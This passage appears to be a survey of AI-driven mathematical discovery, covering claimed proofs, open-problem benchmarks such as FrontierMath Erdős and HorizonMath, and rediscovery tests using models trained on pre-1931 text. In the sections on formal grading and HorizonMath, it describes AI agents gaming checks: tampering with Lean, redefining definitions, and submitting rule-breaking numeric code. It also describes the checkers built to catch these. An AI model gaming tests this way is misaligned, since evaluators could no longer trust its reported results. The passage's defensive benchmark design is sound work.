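In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The Quantum Insider reported that its research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem establishes that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about the data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. The proof passed Lean's formal check, and Scott Aaronson, who had proposed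 the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote that human experts had also worked through and understood it.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Since it came without a readable paper, everything depended on the formal check. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks. (Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

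The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Dozens of people ran Alpöge's code and got the same result without errors. Two separate tools also confirmed that the theorem he proved was identical to Mathlib's statement.

Several programs checked the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in case Lean's own checker had a bug. Two of them have been formally proved never to accept an invalid proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the theorems depend on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

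Claude worked on the proof with Levent Alpöge, whose account Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge's timeline begins with an OpenAI result from 6 October and ends on 16 November. He says he started them on combining two ideas from a simpler problem and found the right setting in which to apply them, but then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." We therefore can't infer from the proof what Claude would have done with a weaker partner or with none.

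On the same day, another mathematician, Ravi Vakil, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. About eight hours later, Torres notes, Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft. Its ideas may still be valuable, but the episode shows how much harder it is to determine whether a long written proof is correct.

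People are now trying to make Alpöge's proof readable. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. So far the guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove outright.

Progress on elliptic curves looks more modest. These are equations such as y² = x³ − 2, and a curve's rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit. Quanta Magazine covered the race in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The three new records are clear progress in measured results, but they are much weaker evidence of new ideas than the unit-distance proof.

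### How the cases stand up to Tao's criticisms

None of the main cases meets all of Tao's criticisms:

| Case | Failures | Cost | Human guidance | Earlier literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems | Not in Weil's post | Thousands of queries | Two people ran the searches | Contained all ten solutions |
| Unit distance | Not in the announcement | No price announced | Only in the write-up | Contained most of the ingredients |
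| Jacobian conjecture | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No known counterexample |
| Ten results | Not in the announcement | About $2,000 for the successes | Help with the papers | OpenAI softened its first claim |
| 372 results | About 3,600 | Rough outside estimate | Mostly one prompt, but few published | Experts still reading |
| Riemann hypothesis | Unclear | Unclear | Substantial | Much of modern number theory |

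Unreported failures are a more serious problem for the ten results than for the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI selected the ten after seeing which problems its model had solved. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of very capable AI. Anthropic therefore couldn't have picked it afterwards for being easy. Shortly before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035.

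The unit-distance proof is the better case for judging what a model can do by itself, though the problem was much less famous. Its main weakness is that the number of failures is unknown, and the October release partly makes up for that. Neither can show when the ability first appeared. Epoch AI notes that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems, so an older model might have been able to prove some of these results if asked.

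Checking that a proof is correct is also different from repeating the work that produced it. *From Solvers to Research* distinguishes rebuilding a formal proof, rerunning the process that found it, and reconstructing the argument independently. Dozens of people have rebuilt the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rerunning the process that found it would require access to the same model and a record of everything Alpöge told it. Rubinstein's guide is an early step towards reconstructing the argument independently.

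### Disputes over credit

A paper can report a new result without crediting everyone who contributed to it. The AI's paper on unit distances did not properly cite several closely related works. Wood observes that readers would assume a human author who did this didn't know the earlier work. That excuse is weaker for a model, which is in some sense familiar with all of it. Another co-author, Victor Wang, asks whether mathematicians who post their papers online meant to let companies use them for headline results that may be worth a lot of money.

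Assigning credit to the AI is also difficult. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of its ten August results, but argued that listing people as authors when AI had generated the proofs entirely would misrepresent who did the work. Alpöge said he had discovered the Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude. Both approaches seem reasonable for these cases, but readers can only judge them if they know what the people did.

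Harrison Dupré (2026) mentions in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the Navier–Stokes result led to a more heated argument about credit. Around the same time, Tao warned in a passage quoted by Willison that a mere rumour of someone working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to finish it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. This would make future claims harder to assess, since outsiders would know less about what people had already worked out.

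### When a hypothesis needs an experiment

A finished proof settles a question in mathematics, but a good argument in biology produces only a hypothesis, which someone has to test on real cells or patients.

In October 2025, Google and Yale University described a drug search that used C2S-Scale, a language model trained on data about individual cells. Some tumours escape the immune system because their cells display too few of the protein fragments that immune cells recognise. The researchers wanted a drug that would make these cells display more fragments, but only where low levels of interferon, an immune signal, were already present. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without interferon.

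The model picked out silmitasertib, a drug that earlier work had not clearly linked to this effect. The team then tested the prediction on a type of human cell that was not in the model's training data. The drug had no effect by itself, and a low dose of interferon had a modest one. Together they increased the display by about 50%.

Testing each treatment separately was important because the interferon alone could have caused the whole increase seen with the combination. The result is good evidence for this prediction, and the model couldn't have looked up the outcome. But a single confirmed prediction gives no success rate, and a drug that works on cells in a dish may fail in a patient for many reasons. Finding out whether this one works in patients would take more laboratory work and then clinical trials, which usually last years.

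## Benchmarks made of unsolved problems

Few of the announced discoveries came with a count of failures, as Tao complained. During 2026, researchers built several benchmarks that fix a list of open math problems in advance, so readers can count the failures too. Because nobody knows the answers yet, some benchmarks use only problems whose solutions a program can check directly, and others require a formal proof.

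### Hard to find, easy to check

A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking the finished grid takes a minute. This difference is called the generator–verifier gap, and it is very large for some open problems in mathematics.

A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. The rows + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − + make one of size 4. The second and third rows match in the first and last positions and differ in the other two, and every other pair also matches in exactly two positions.

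Mathematicians conjecture that such grids exist for every size that is a multiple of 4, but for years 668 was the smallest of these sizes with no known grid. A grid of that size has 446,224 cells, and the number of ways to fill them has more than 134,000 digits, so trying them all is hopeless. But a computer can easily check a proposed grid by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows.

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a benchmark of unsolved problems. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution to one that Epoch AI had added six months earlier, and credited three people and Claude.

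### FrontierMath: Open Problems

This benchmark began early in 2026 with 14 problems and had grown to 50 by the end of July. Each problem has its own checking program, called a verifier. Some problems require a single object, like the Hadamard matrix. Others require a method that works for every whole number, which no program can confirm by trying cases. For those, the verifier runs the method on large numbers for which nobody has an answer. Epoch AI regards success on these numbers as strong evidence of a general solution, but not proof.

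The problems fall into four tiers according to how much a solution would matter to mathematicians. Epoch AI defines the tiers roughly as follows, and the examples come from the launch:

| Tier | Who would take an interest | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Mostly specialists | Build a network that gives a lower bound on a certain Ramsey number |
| Solid result | Researchers in the subfield, who would be happy to produce such work regularly | Construct certain surfaces with as many singular points as one likes |
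| Major advance | A typical number theorist or graph theorist, who would learn at least the outline | Find a polynomial whose symmetries form a group called M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field | Find a method to tell whether a knot comes undone if its string may pass through itself once |

AI solved its first problem on the FrontierMath Open Problems list in March. The mathematician Will Brian had contributed the problem as "moderately interesting", and it came from a paper he wrote with Paul Larson in 2019. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the two had tried several times to solve it, and Brian planned to publish the AI's solution. On 1 May the official count of AI solutions was still at most one, according to *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* on the forecasting site Metaculus.

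More solutions followed over the summer, and it became harder to tell whether humans or AI deserved the credit. In August a team of people working with AI found the M23 polynomial. One of them said, "The boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear." Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans, because it credited AI only if AI had clearly contributed the core ideas. It provisionally marked the Hadamard matrix problem as solved by AI.

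In September it added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people probably couldn't have solved without AI but that AI didn't solve alone. It moved several problems to that label and suggested counting them as AI solutions in any comparison that uses only two labels. So the tally of AI solutions depends partly on a labeling rule that changed during the year.

The ratings of importance have changed too. In July Epoch AI removed Brian's problem, which concerns hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points), because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough. That judgement may be fair, but Epoch AI made it after AI had solved the problem, and rating problems in advance was meant to prevent such revisions.

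### Problems that may have no solution

A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. If the object doesn't exist, or is too big for the verifier to handle, no system can pass. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of its problems are unsolvable in this sense, or 5 to 20 in a list of 50. It left out problems where mathematicians generally expect no solution, since failing to find a counterexample to a true conjecture reveals nothing about a system's ability.

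Verifiers can also be faulty. In July Epoch AI dropped two problems, including the knot problem in the table, because their verifiers would not have reliably recognised correct solutions. In September it dropped another because the smallest counterexample might be too large to check.

The successes are therefore much more informative than the failures. Epoch AI doesn't publish a percentage score for each model, because it removes problems once someone has solved them. The benchmark can show that AI has solved some problems of a given importance, but it is less useful for comparing models.

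### HorizonMath

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes HorizonMath, a benchmark that does give scores. It had 101 problems at launch and now has 113, ten of which people have already solved. Anyone can download its verifiers, whereas Epoch AI charges for access to its own, and only OpenAI had bought access by September.

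Some of the problems require finding an object that may not exist. In a Latin square of size 10, each row and each column contains every digit from 0 to 9 once. Two of these squares are orthogonal if overlaying them produces all 100 possible pairs of digits. Mathematicians have found pairs of orthogonal squares, but nobody knows whether three can all be orthogonal to one another. A program could quickly check three proposed squares. But if no such trio exists, the problem will stay unsolved on HorizonMath however good the models get.

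Other problems require a better object than the best one published, by any margin. Most require a closed form, or exact formula, for a number that people can only calculate approximately. For example, adding up enough terms of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … gives about 1.645, and the closed form of the infinite sum is π²/6.

HorizonMath grades a proposed formula by calculating its value and comparing up to 20 digits with the known value. GPT-5.4 Pro found a formula for a constant of about 1.77425 that comes up in a calculation about spinors, objects used in physics. The formula agreed with the known value to 140 digits. Agreement that close is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence, but it isn't a proof, so Wang and colleagues treat such formulas as strong conjectures until somebody proves them.

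A model could submit code that calculates the number, and so get the right digits without finding a formula. Wang and colleagues therefore use another language model to check for forbidden methods. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 10 problems and gave 50 more answers that had the right digits but were rejected for breaking the rules. The model that checks the answers may sometimes be wrong, so some of those 50 rejections may be too.

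GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, had the best score, 13 out of 113. It solved seven of the ten problems that people had already solved and six of the other 103, and experts checked all six. GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved three of the six, so those three are weaker evidence about the newer model if its training data included the earlier answers. None of the six came from the hardest level, which Wang and colleagues reserve for major breakthroughs.

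### Grading by formal proof

Most open problems are about whether some general statement is true, so the answer has to be a proof and there is no object to check. A benchmark can still grade answers automatically if it requires the proofs to be written in Lean.

The benchmark's makers write each conjecture in Lean, and the AI system has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. A false conjecture is therefore still solvable, unlike a search for an object that doesn't exist. (In rare cases Lean's axioms may not settle a statement either way, and then the task is impossible.)

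An AI agent that controls its own computer may try to cheat, so its proofs need stricter checking than a mathematician's. Adamczewski and Bloom use two isolated systems. The model works on the first, and only the text of its proof goes to the second for checking, so tampering with the model's copy of Lean doesn't help.

On the second system, a program called Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly the right statement and leaves every definition unchanged. Otherwise a model could redefine "prime" as "odd" and prove something trivial about primes. Comparator also rejects proofs that use any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and then has Lean check every step again.

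This doesn't guarantee that the Lean statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, one problem that Tsoukalas and colleagues gave their system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, used the word "density", which can have several meanings. The system disproved the conjecture for one meaning and proved it for another, and a third version remains open.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom's website listed 652 unsolved Erdős problems in August 2026. Bloom chose 65 of them for FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Epoch AI released on 1 September. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and left out any whose solution wouldn't merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

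The 65 problems became 68 conjectures because some have several parts. One of these is to find the fewest colours needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number. Settling the question could earn three of the 68 points.

Adamczewski and Bloom took the Lean statements for 50 of the conjectures from an open collection that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the statements for the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

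Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, but it could use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. It could also save notes and delegate work to other agents.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

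One of Astra's solutions concerns the prime numbers that divide the sums of pairs of numbers in a set. For the set 1, 2, 3, 4, the sums are 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and the primes that divide them are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in their first joint paper that, for any set of n numbers, the count of such primes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n. Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. For a million numbers, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000, though both bounds leave out a constant factor.

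The other solution disproved a conjecture about colouring networks so that linked points get different colours. A network is bipartite if two colours are enough. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it was very nearly bipartite. Astra proved that three colours always suffice when the pieces are close enough to bipartite.

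The gap between 3% and 0% is too small on its own to rank the models. A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem would score zero about one time in eight. Better evidence that Astra is ahead comes from extra attempts Epoch AI made outside the official test, in which Astra solved the same two problems every time.

Epoch AI also had to correct its cost figures. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the test used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. At the correct prices, Astra's failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also solved a third problem, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because its $405 cost was over the limit.

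### What more attempts found

That third problem dates from 1931 and was the first on Bloom's list. It concerns sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set's largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

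Epoch AI went on to give Astra larger budgets, different set-ups and repeated attempts. Including the official run, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Colouring networks that are nearly bipartite | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
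| 126 | Primes that divide sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast the number of links can grow in networks that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. The later solutions were more expensive because Epoch AI spent most of the extra money on problems that Astra never solved.

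Astra sometimes reached the same result by different arguments. On first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the four proofs about primes contained three different arguments, and that the six disproofs about colouring also contained three. This variety is some evidence against a single lucky guess, although they say it will take time to judge how different the arguments are.

### Why 3% and 17 solved problems are both right

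By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%, according to Epoch AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The 3% score is lower because it measures what one model solved with one attempt per problem under fixed limits, whereas the 25% includes every problem solved by anyone, with any model and any amount of money or help.

Repeated attempts make a big difference when success is uncertain. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three. Three of the five problems Astra solved also needed more than $300.

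But having the budget for a few more tries with the same model probably doesn't explain all the later solutions. After Epoch AI's extra attempts, 63 problems remained unsolved, and Astra had failed at least twice on 56 of them. Twelve of the 63 were solved by the end of October, so at least five of those 12 must have been among the 56.

One possibility is a better model, since the benchmark score comes from a pre-release version of Astra and others could use anything. Another is a better scaffold. In First Proof's third batch, for example, a scaffold built around Astra did better than Astra alone, though it cost about 50 times as much.

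A third possibility is that the outside solvers didn't have to write their proofs in Lean. The original proof about unit distances was 18 pages long. Epoch AI reports that a full Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep older theorem that was missing from Lean's main library. A paper can cite such a theorem, but in Lean someone has to prove it first.

A much shorter Lean version assumes two older theorems without proving them, so FrontierMath Erdős would reject it. A model could therefore solve one of the 68 problems correctly and still score nothing, because it ran out of money while proving theorems in Lean that experts already accept.

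Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributed. A useful experiment would be to run the system behind OpenAI's October release under Epoch AI's limits, and then again allowing it to submit ordinary written proofs.

### The same models on easier conjectures

The choice of problems can matter even more than the budget. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, tested models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work to which anyone can propose entries. As in FrontierMath Erdős, the models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without access to the internet. The results were very different:

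| Test | Limit per problem | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open, all 492 conjectures | $50 | 30% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OEIS Open, 100 chosen at random | $200 | 44% (Claude Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Erdős, 68 conjectures | $300 | 3% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Claude Fable 5 scored 44% on one test and 0% on the other, even though its spending limit was higher on the second. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43% and 0%. It would therefore be misleading to say that a model "solves 44% of open problems" without naming the test.

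Most of the encyclopedia's conjectures have probably received little attention. When assembling the set, Tsoukalas and colleagues asked a language model to choose interesting problems but avoid famous ones. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures. For 47%, the encyclopedia lists no links or references for the sequence. Bloom, by contrast, favoured problems that many people had tried.

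The larger set is still useful for studying how the conditions affect a score. AlphaProof Nexus, an elaborate system that keeps a population of partial proofs and improves them by a kind of evolution, had solved 44 of the 492 conjectures. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 at a similar cost per solution, with little more than a text editor, a command line and some mathematical software. AlphaProof Nexus relied on an older model, so the comparison doesn't show that simple scaffolds are always better.

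Adamczewski also gave some models the library of papers, or a more complex scaffold that let them delegate work, but neither improved their scores. Each tenfold increase in spending raised scores by roughly ten percentage points. If that pattern held on the 100 conjectures, going from 44% to 54% would cost about $2,000 per problem.

Some of these conjectures may be easier than intended because of mistakes in their Lean statements. Adamczewski checked Claude Opus 4.8's solutions with Comparator, which rejected the proofs of five conjectures whose statements had a technical defect. It also accepted two proofs that the original checker had not been able to finish checking, so the total fell only from 147 to 144.

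Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran their system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it solved nine. This rate of about 2.5% can't easily be compared with Astra's 3%, because they attempted every statement that volunteers had written in Lean, including variants and separate parts of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine results belonged to seven problems, only four of which were clearly solved. For one of the others, the system had settled two of the three parts, and for another it had solved only a variant.

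### One person's list

FrontierMath Erdős avoids the weakness of using whatever problems are available, but its selection depends heavily on Bloom's taste. He had previously criticised people for treating the problems on his website as a benchmark, since they vary so much in difficulty and importance. He calls his selection very personal and admits that it leans towards his favourite subjects.

Seven of the problems, for instance, concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. A single new idea about these sets might solve several of the seven, although Bloom would be surprised if it solved them all. An AI system that produced that idea could gain a few percentage points from one discovery.

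Erdős also worked on only part of mathematics, so the benchmark is strongest in number theory and combinatorics. Epoch AI warns against treating it as a sample of the whole subject. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that mathematicians are studying what makes Erdős's problems unusual to understand how AI might change the rest of the field.

Careful selection can't guarantee that a problem needs a new idea either. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, problem 548 in the table, dates from 1962. Mathematicians had proved it in many special cases, and a standard collection of Erdős's problems called it one of the most tantalising in its area. Astra's proof is short enough for Adamczewski and Bloom to summarise in a paragraph. The proof lists all the ways to order the points of a network and counts certain links in two ways.

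The proof may use a clever idea that everyone had missed, or the problem may always have been easier than it looked. Solving the problem would add as much to the score as solving problem 571, whose proof Bloom considers the most difficult of the five.

FrontierMath Erdős also gives no credit for some valuable results that fall short of a solution. Suppose a model proved that an Erdős conjecture would imply the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Mathematicians might regard that as the last word on the Erdős conjecture for now, because proving it would be at least as hard as proving the Collatz conjecture.

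### When solved problems leave the test

An open problem stops being open as soon as someone publishes a solution, and later models may learn that solution from their training data. A benchmark made of these problems therefore runs out of usable ones faster as AI systems solve more of them, whereas an exam can use the same questions for years if nobody leaks them.

FrontierMath: Open Problems retires each problem when someone solves it. FrontierMath Erdős keeps its solved problems, because a model with a training data cutoff before August 2026 can't have been trained on any of the solutions. As of late October, every model Epoch AI had tested had a cutoff before then. For models with later cutoffs, Epoch AI can leave out the problems solved before the cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

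Excluding problems whose solutions were in a model's training data solves the contamination problem but changes what the score means. If the training data included solutions to all 17 problems that people and AI systems had solved by 29 October, 51 would remain. Astra would score 0% on those 51, because both of its official solutions are among the 17. The remaining problems are also the ones with the most failed attempts, so a future model could be much better than Astra and still get a low score.

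A problem still has some use after a model solves it. If a later model fails on it, even though the solution may be in its training data, that is some evidence that the later model is weaker at mathematics. A success would be much harder to interpret.

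## Asking models to rediscover known science

A solved problem doesn't reliably test reasoning in a model that has read the solution. A rediscovery test avoids this by keeping a famous discovery out of the training data. Researchers give the model what people knew beforehand and see whether it makes the discovery too. They can grade the attempt because they have the answer. Unlike with an open problem, they also know that the discovery was possible and that it mattered.

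### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a newspaper article that summarises a report in *Nature*, Hassabis thinks this could test for artificial general intelligence. (Wolf had suggested trying something similar with a recent discovery.)

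In May 2026, David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues turned the idea into a protocol. The developers of an AI system hand over its design and explain how they train it. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough and gathers all the knowledge available before it. The system can train on this material and consult it during the test, but gets nothing from later years. Next, the testers tell the system which puzzles scientists of the time were trying to solve.

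While the system works, a team of experts acts as its research assistant. If the system requests an experimental result, the team provides it, as long as scientists of the period had it or could have obtained it. For example, a system working on Einstein's earlier theory, special relativity, might request evidence on whether the Earth's motion changes the speed of light. The team could reply that Michelson and Morley looked for a change in the 1880s and found none. The team would refuse a request to fly a very accurate clock around the world, because scientists of the period could not have done it.

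The test ends when the system presents its answer or gives up. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it. Benrimoh and colleagues leave open how much time a system should get and how many breakthroughs it would have to reproduce.

Posing the puzzles without giving hints is hard because the people who choose them know which ones turned out to matter. Benrimoh and colleagues warn about this, but one of their own examples gives too much away. They suggest asking a system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed time dilation in 1905, and it is a consequence of the theory the system is supposed to discover.

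The cutoff date can also leave hints in the training data. Einstein developed general relativity from the equivalence principle, the idea that someone in a small closed box can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) traces this idea to 1907, when Einstein was writing a review article. The published review included it, so a complete library of physics up to 1911 would too. Hassabis's model would therefore start with the idea Einstein called the happiest thought of his life. Working out the rest of the theory would still be an extraordinary achievement, but testing whether a model can come up with the equivalence principle requires an earlier cutoff.

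### Models trained on old text

The easiest way to run such a test would be to tell a current model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. For instance, a model pretending to live in 1910 might advise against Russian bonds because of the 1917 revolution, without mentioning it. Some researchers therefore train models from scratch on old text.

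Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters, Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900 to see whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He gave it descriptions of effects that people could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Dim blue light can do this even when bright red light can't, which is odd if light is only a wave. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets. Hla's model once produced a similar idea, that light breaks up into many independent pulses.

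The model got no further than that. It also failed to reach general relativity, although Hla gave it a thought experiment about a lift that had helped Einstein develop the theory. According to 张, the model mostly imitated the style of old writing about physics without grasping how the ideas fit together.

Even the near miss is weak evidence. Newton thought light was made of particles, so a version of the idea was available in old books. Also, if a researcher reads enough answers, one of them will probably resemble a famous theory. Researchers who report a near miss should say how many answers the model gave, just as those who report a solved problem should say how many problems the model tried.

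Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They want to know whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935.

Researchers have so far tried easier tasks. In one test, models that had never read about digital computers were shown a few short Python programs and had to write new ones. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. Given a program that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, one of the models, talkie, wrote a program that moves it back by changing a plus sign to a minus.

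### How later facts got in

Talkie contains some information that no one had in 1930. A smaller early version gave Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed three of his laws, though it got two of the dates wrong. The full version contains a little information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

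Levine and colleagues explain that this can happen when the records give the wrong date for a modern document, or when an old book contains newer material. For example, a novel from 1890 might include an introduction from 1955. The team used a program to filter out documents containing telltale phrases from later years, but it missed some.

Modern AI can also contaminate a model trained on old text while helping to build it. The most accurate programs for reading scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts, so Levine and colleagues used conventional ones. But they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers when training talkie to hold a conversation, and after that training the smaller version answered in listicles.

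A single page about relativity in the training data could invalidate the Einstein test, and nobody can read 260 billion tokens to look for it. Researchers instead measure a model's "surprise" at descriptions of events from different years. If a model gives a text of n bytes the probability p, its surprise is −log₂(p)/n bits per byte, so among texts of the same length, less likely ones have higher surprise. For example, if the model gives a 20-letter phrase a probability of about one in a million, or 2⁻²⁰, and each letter takes up one byte, the surprise is 20/20 = 1 bit per byte.

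Levine and colleagues tried this with nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and also tested the models with questions about them. In several historical models, surprise began to rise around the cutoff, sometimes slightly before.

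However, the rise doesn't prove that the cutoff is clean. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, found a gradual rise that began before that date. The court chronicles that dominate the later part of its training text end in 1820. Other models of old Chinese text also showed a rise, including some without that cutoff. An average over thousands of events would barely change if the model had read one article about general relativity, so this method can detect a large leak but not a small one.

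### What a weak model's failure shows

Historical models are still much weaker than modern ones. To measure the difference, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computing. Talkie did about as well as the twin at understanding language and handling numbers, but worse overall. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap.

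Bad scans are probably part of the reason. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventionally scanned text did 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works, given the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70%.

Better scanning won't make up for the shortage of old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT from 2022. Such a model would be far less capable than those that have been solving open problems in mathematics. A cutoff in 1911 would leave even less text. Developers might close some of the gap by training a historical model to reason, since old textbooks are full of exercises with answers.

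For now, the failure of a model like Hla's is little evidence about whether language models in general could have found relativity. As a control, researchers could first ask a model trained on text up to 1900 to work out something any good physicist of the time could have calculated, such as the length of a year on an invented planet. If it can't do that, we should expect it to fail at relativity too. If a small model with no later text in its training data did find relativity, its size would make the result even more impressive.

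### Research problems without their solutions

Another option is to use a modern model and disguise the discovery. For an early version of the test in *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) rewrote landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms. Such a puzzle might describe a committee whose members rely on each other so much that none of them is useful alone, and ask for a remedy. One answer is to send a few random members home before each meeting. This corresponds to dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training.

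A capable model may recognize a discovery despite a disguise like that, so the current version uses discoveries that should be too recent to appear in the models' training data. They come from 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

One language model turns a paper's summary into a statement of the problem without the solution. Another, which can't search the web or run experiments, proposes a method and revises it using its own criticism and that of a language model acting as an outside reviewer. A language model then grades the method from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 for feasibility and completeness counts as a success.

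The models succeeded on over 70% of the problems but came up with the published solution less than 19% of the time. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were solving problems rather than remembering papers, and the low match rate counts against simple recall. But nobody built the proposed methods to see whether they worked, and the grader, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the models under test.

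Twenty AI researchers also compared some of the models' solutions with published ones, without knowing which was which. These problems came from the following year's conference. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the solutions, and either it or Mistral-24B acted as the outside reviewer. The table shows how often the experts preferred the model's solution, leaving out ties:

| What the experts compared | GPT-OSS-120B as reviewer | Mistral-24B as reviewer | Combined |
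|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it solves the problem | 76.2% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| Originality | 72.1% | 58.7% | 65.2% |
| Feasibility | 48.9% | 56.0% | 52.6% |

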